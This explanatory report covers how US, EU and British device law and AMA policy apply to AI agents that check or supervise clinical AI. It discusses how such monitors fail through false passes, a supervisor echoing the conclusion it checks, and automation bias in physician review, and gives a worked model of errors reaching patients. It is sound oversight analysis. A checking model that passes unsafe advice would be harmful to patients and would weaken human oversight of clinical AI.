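Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports the framework's main principle, which is that an agent needs supporting evidence and consistently good performance to take on a clinical function. Four questions apply the principle. They deal with the tasks an agent may perform, the situations in which it may perform them, and who is accountable for its actions. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, adds that the questions are also meant to guide liability and licensure. On 29 October the AMA published a second framework, on how to divide responsibility for AI's decisions, actions and failures, according to Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

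By this principle, a supervising agent would need its own evidence, because stopping a prescription is a clinical function, just as writing one is. Good results for the prescribing agent don't show that its supervisor would notice the remaining mistakes.

The AMA's other statements on human oversight are stricter. In policies adopted in June 2026, it called AI an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker", and considered physician oversight essential whenever AI is used in patient care. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes another framework, from August, and reports that the AMA insists humans must stay in the loop and can't be replaced.

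These positions seem to conflict. If an agent can earn clinical authority through evidence, enough evidence might justify letting it act without a physician's approval, which the June policy seems to rule out. One way to reconcile them is to let agents carry out tasks under a physician who is responsible for the results. This doesn't settle whether the physician must approve every action, as in the first phase of Utah's pilot, or only supervise the service and check samples.

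### The FDA: it depends on who acts on the verdict

US law treats software as a medical device if its developer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
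- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

None of these conditions mentions a model that checks another model, so the status of a verifier has to be inferred from how people use it:

| Use of the check | Probable status in the US |
|---|---|
| Grading a benchmark | Not a device, because the verdict affects no patient |
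| Sorting past answers for physicians to review | Probably not a device if it only measures quality |
| Advising a clinician about a live recommendation, with reasons | Exempt if it meets all four conditions |
| Blocking or releasing advice to a patient by itself | Probably a device, because no professional reviews the verdict |

The same model could therefore move from the second row to the fourth without a change to its code. Mayo Clinic's judge is in the second row because it ran after patients had received their answers. If the hospital let it withhold answers, the third and fourth conditions would no longer be met.

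The FDA's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, isn't binding but shows how the agency interprets the law. It excludes time-critical advice from the exemption because a clinician in a hurry can't properly review the basis for it, so an alarm about a possible heart attack probably wouldn't qualify. Since the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could help a supervising agent that recommends stopping a drug and explains why. A bare "Yes" or "No", like the verdict of AgentClinic's moderator, would still give a clinician no reasoning to review.

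If a check is a device, its manufacturer must have a quality management system and, for most devices that carry real risk, the FDA's authorisation before sale. The manufacturer must also report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause them if they recurred. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission.

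A 2022 law lets a manufacturer ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, and then make those changes without a new submission. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan describe each change, the test it must pass and the risks it brings. The developer of a supervising agent could promise, for example, to adopt a newer language model only if it catches at least as many severe errors as the current one on a fixed set of cases. Such a plan is useful only if the developer controls the model version. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the change may reach patients before anyone has run the test.

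US law is weaker on monitoring after release. The FDA relies heavily on reports of harm, and it can order studies of particular devices, but it has no general rule requiring AI developers to keep measuring accuracy. Relying on reports suits devices that fail visibly, but a false pass is much harder to notice because the advice looks approved. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends monitoring plans for AI devices, and in September 2025 the FDA asked the public how it should measure their performance in practice. The AMA has also called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI. ADVOCATE may become an early test of the agency's approach, because its heart-failure agents will need authorisation.

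### The EU: a model can't be the human overseer

The EU's binding Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if the decision could lead to serious deterioration or surgery, and class III if the decision could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before sale.

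The regulation has no category for AI that checks AI, but one of its classification rules puts software that "influences the use of a device" in the same class as that device. A supervising agent that can stop a heart-failure agent seems to fit this description, so it would probably face the same scrutiny as the heart-failure agent. A developer couldn't easily argue that the supervisor is low-risk just because it never prescribes anything.

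Manufacturers must also actively collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if a patient died. These rules are a stronger basis for monitoring than the US has, but the regulation doesn't specify how manufacturers should look for false passes.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. These include most AI medical devices that a notified body must assess, as well as AI systems that are safety components of such devices. The Act's definition of a safety component includes one that fulfils a safety function for a product or another AI system, which describes a supervising agent well.

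The EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Hospitals must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A second model can help these people but can't replace them, because the Act requires oversight by "natural persons".

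The Act requires human oversight to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a physician doesn't necessarily have to approve every output. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for diagnoses.

The duty also doesn't apply to medical devices yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028, and a separate proposal in December 2025 would stop these requirements from applying directly to medical devices. Under the original date or either proposal, a hospital using a supervising agent in December 2026 has to follow device law but not yet the Act's rules on high-risk devices.

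### Britain: device law and clinical safety officers

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces medical device regulations from 2002. They cover software with a medical purpose but put much of it in the lowest class, where manufacturers declare compliance themselves. The government plans to move many of these products into higher classes. Until it does, an agent that checks AI diagnoses could face less scrutiny before sale in Britain than in the EU.

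Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to run a system for monitoring their devices after sale. They must report most kinds of serious incident within 15 days, as in the EU. British device law has no equivalent of the AI Act's human-oversight duty.

The MHRA's most relevant advice is a set of non-binding principles for machine learning that it published in 2021 with the FDA and Health Canada. One is to use the best available methods to create a reference standard and to understand its limitations. Another is to test the human and the AI as a team instead of the model alone. The principles don't mention verifiers, but both of these apply directly to them.

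The MHRA included a service that monitors AI, made by the company Newton's Tree, among the first five products in its AI Airlock, a programme for testing products with regulators before the rules are settled. The service checks for signs that AI tools in hospitals are getting worse. This can help detect a decline across many patients, but it doesn't establish whether the advice given to one patient is safe. In September 2025 the agency also set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare.

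In England, the health service has its own binding standards for digital products. Both the manufacturer and the hospital must name a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who reviews the product's hazards and signs off on how to control them. A hospital could list false passes as a hazard.

### What a verifier would have to show

The table applies these rules and recommendations to a verifier that affects patients' care. "Required" means that the item is already mandatory under device law in at least one of the three jurisdictions if the verifier is a device. "Recommended" means that the item comes from an official guidance document or set of principles. "Inferred" means that the item follows from the purpose of the rules or from the failures described in earlier sections, but no current rule or guidance states it explicitly for verifiers.

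| What the developer shows | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, including what happens after each verdict | Required | Device law in all three jurisdictions |
| Source of the reference answers | Recommended | The 2021 principles and the FDA's draft guidance |
| Error rate of the reference answers | Inferred | The principles' advice to understand a reference's limitations |
| Match rule | Inferred | Error rates have no clear meaning without it |
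| Validation against independent clinicians, by severity of error | Inferred | Device law requires validation and risk analysis, but not this test |
| Results by patient group | Recommended | The FDA's draft guidance |
| Version control, and revalidation after important changes | Required | Device law in all three jurisdictions |
| Log of every verdict and its evidence | Inferred | The AI Act will require logs if its duties take effect for devices |
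| Escalation to a clinician | Inferred | Human oversight needs someone who can still intervene |
| Named responsible person | Required | EU device law, for the manufacturer's regulatory compliance |

The two requirements most specific to a verifier concern its match rule and the error rate of its reference answers, and both are inferred rather than stated explicitly. A developer could therefore satisfy a general request for validation with a high agreement rate, even if the rule accepted "aortic dissection" for a type A dissection and the reference answers came from unchecked notes. An assessor who knows these weaknesses could still ask about them under the general duty to prove that a device is safe.

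Clinicians are already getting similar advice. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to reading studies of medical AI, recommends asking how the researchers defined the correct label, what happens when the model is wrong and who bears the consequences. It also suggests deciding before deployment who is accountable. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* says the association will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evaluation and validation. Some of the inferred items could therefore become formal recommendations.

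Validation by severity would take the most work. To show with 95% confidence that a verifier misses no more than 5% of severe errors, a developer would need about 72 real or planted severe errors, and the verifier would have to catch all of them. Showing the same separately for patients over and under 75 would take 72 in each group. The number of errors needed explains why published studies report overall agreement, but it doesn't seem excessive for a check that can release advice to patients.

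The AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* also recommends some items that the table leaves out: governance in proportion to a system's intended use and potential harm, monitoring throughout its life, and disclosure of the algorithm's confidence in its output. A confidence score needs its own test, because a false pass would be more dangerous if the verifier reported 95% confidence in it.

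EU device law requires the manufacturer to have someone responsible for regulatory compliance, but this person may never see the check's verdicts. The hospital also needs someone who can switch off the check, tell clinicians and contact affected patients. The AMA calls establishing accountability "the first and most essential step" in adopting AI, and assigns it to a health system's executives.

### When physicians check the AI

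The AMA's demand for physician oversight assumes that physicians notice when the AI is wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this assumption in a Lahore trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, which Bihorac (2026) describes in *When you work with intelligent machines*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the AI's advice on three cases.

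In one case, a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited results from an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received.

The physicians given some flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those given only accurate advice. The average understates the effect of a bad suggestion, because only half of the cases had one. If the first group also scored 84.9% on its three cases with accurate advice, and all the cases were equally hard, it must have scored about 62% on the other three, roughly 23 points lower. Since everyone took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians would have done better alone.

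In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0%. Ordinary AI predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3. Showing clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the biased model recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that an explanation is enough to make human review effective, although a highlighted X-ray explains much less than a written argument with sources.

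Experience helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
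|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The experiment compares wrong advice only with right advice, so it can't show how well the radiologists would have done without any.

All three experiments used prepared cases and planted errors, and physicians may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some evidence of this from a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers tested whether they could distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who hadn't. They did little better than chance, and found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis,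 tests or treatment. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that physicians didn't simply adopt the chatbot's content. They may be right, but the result would have been the same if physicians had barely used the assessments. The comparison also doesn't isolate cases where the chatbot was wrong, which matter most for oversight.

The evidence therefore doesn't justify dropping human review. Physicians identify some diagnoses that models miss, and they can examine the patient, ask questions that neither model raised, and take responsibility for the decision. But the experiments do cast doubt on a common form of review, in which a physician reads the AI's conclusion and then approves it, so a regulator that requires a human signature may get much less protection than it expects.

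An obvious remedy is to ask physicians for their own view first, as recommended in a recent *JAMA Internal Medicine* review that Bihorac cites. Results so far are mixed. When 48 physicians listened to heart sounds with an increasingly unreliable AI, recording their own judgement first didn't make them more accurate overall. In a trial with 70 US physicians, reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, but the difference wasn't significant.

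In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from that trial, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases if it had seen them first, but in only 3% if it hadn't. A supervising agent that reads the doctor agent's conclusion before forming its own might echo it in the same way. Having the supervisor assess the patient first and compare afterwards would be safer, though it would take more time and computing. Bihorac recommends that, before buying a diagnostic tool, hospitals ask for a similar demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's.

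### An automated check as an addition

The case for automated checks is strongest when they add to human review. A model can read every exchange, at any hour, while physicians at most hospitals could read only a sample. A judge like Mayo Clinic's can flag the exchanges most likely to need their review.

The main objection is that people may pay less attention once they know that a machine has already checked. Whether the check still helps then depends on how much attention it costs. Let $s$ be the share of errors that the check flags, $d$ the share of those real alarms that the physician dismisses, and $h$ the share of errors the physician finds among the answers that the check passed. The share of errors that reach patients is

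$$u = sd + (1 - s)(1 - h)$$

Suppose a physician working alone would catch 60 of 100 wrong recommendations. The other values in the table are also assumptions.

| Arrangement | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 40 |
| Check flags 80%, and the physician stays as attentive as before | 8 |
| Check flags 80%, but the physician finds only 20% of what it misses | 16 |
| The same, and the physician dismisses a quarter of the real alarms | 36 |
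| Check flags 30%, and the physician finds only 20% of what it misses | 56 |

A good check can make care safer even if it makes the physician much less careful. But dismissed alarms remove most of the benefit, and a weak check makes care less safe than having no check. With the same loss of attention and no dismissed alarms, the check has to flag half of all errors just to keep care as safe as it was without one. Validating the check by itself would measure only $s$. A hospital also needs to measure $d$ and $h$, which means testing the physician and the check together, as the 2021 principles recommend.

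There are few real figures for $d$. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found four that reported how often clinicians overrode the alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. Those rates include false alarms that clinicians were right to override, so the share of real alarms they dismissed could be much lower. Most of the studies (32 of 50) reported only technical performance, with nothing on how the system fitted into clinicians' work or how many of them used it.

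The design of the alarm might also affect attention. Bihorac describes a preprint in which Chinese medical students worked on cases with one of two AI tools or with none. One tool gave answers on request, while the other only prompted students to explain their reasoning. A week after losing access, 24.6% of the students who had started with the prompts solved a difficult new case, compared with 14.4% of those who could request answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. This result comes from learners and a single case, so it is weak evidence about experienced physicians. It suggests trying alarms that show a question, such as "Have you seen Tuesday's potassium result?", instead of a warning that a prescription is unsafe.

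### Oversight after launch

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, makes the much stronger claim that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". The article reports that a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies found that none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing.

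The article doesn't name the review, so the claim is hard to check. The review of 50 studies also includes 12 prospective deployments, but it is about predictive performance and nothing indicates that it is the source. Even if Yesil's summary is accurate, the conclusion goes too far, because a hospital may have formal oversight that a study doesn't report, especially if the paper is about accuracy. The finding is therefore better evidence of a gap in what researchers publish than of what hospitals do. The sample is also small. Even with none in 12, up to about 26% of similar studies could report such a mechanism.

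This gap is still worrying because errors after launch are the ones that reach patients. In a short review of clinical AI agents, Ardic (2026) also finds relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice and describes human oversight as a safeguard that has to be part of deployment, not a property of the agent.

A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in April proposes that physicians meet weekly, every two weeks or monthly to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations since the last meeting, including delayed consequences of earlier care. A service with 10,000 recommendations a month could not realistically review every patient, so its meetings would probably have to cover only the serious outcomes and a random sample of the rest.
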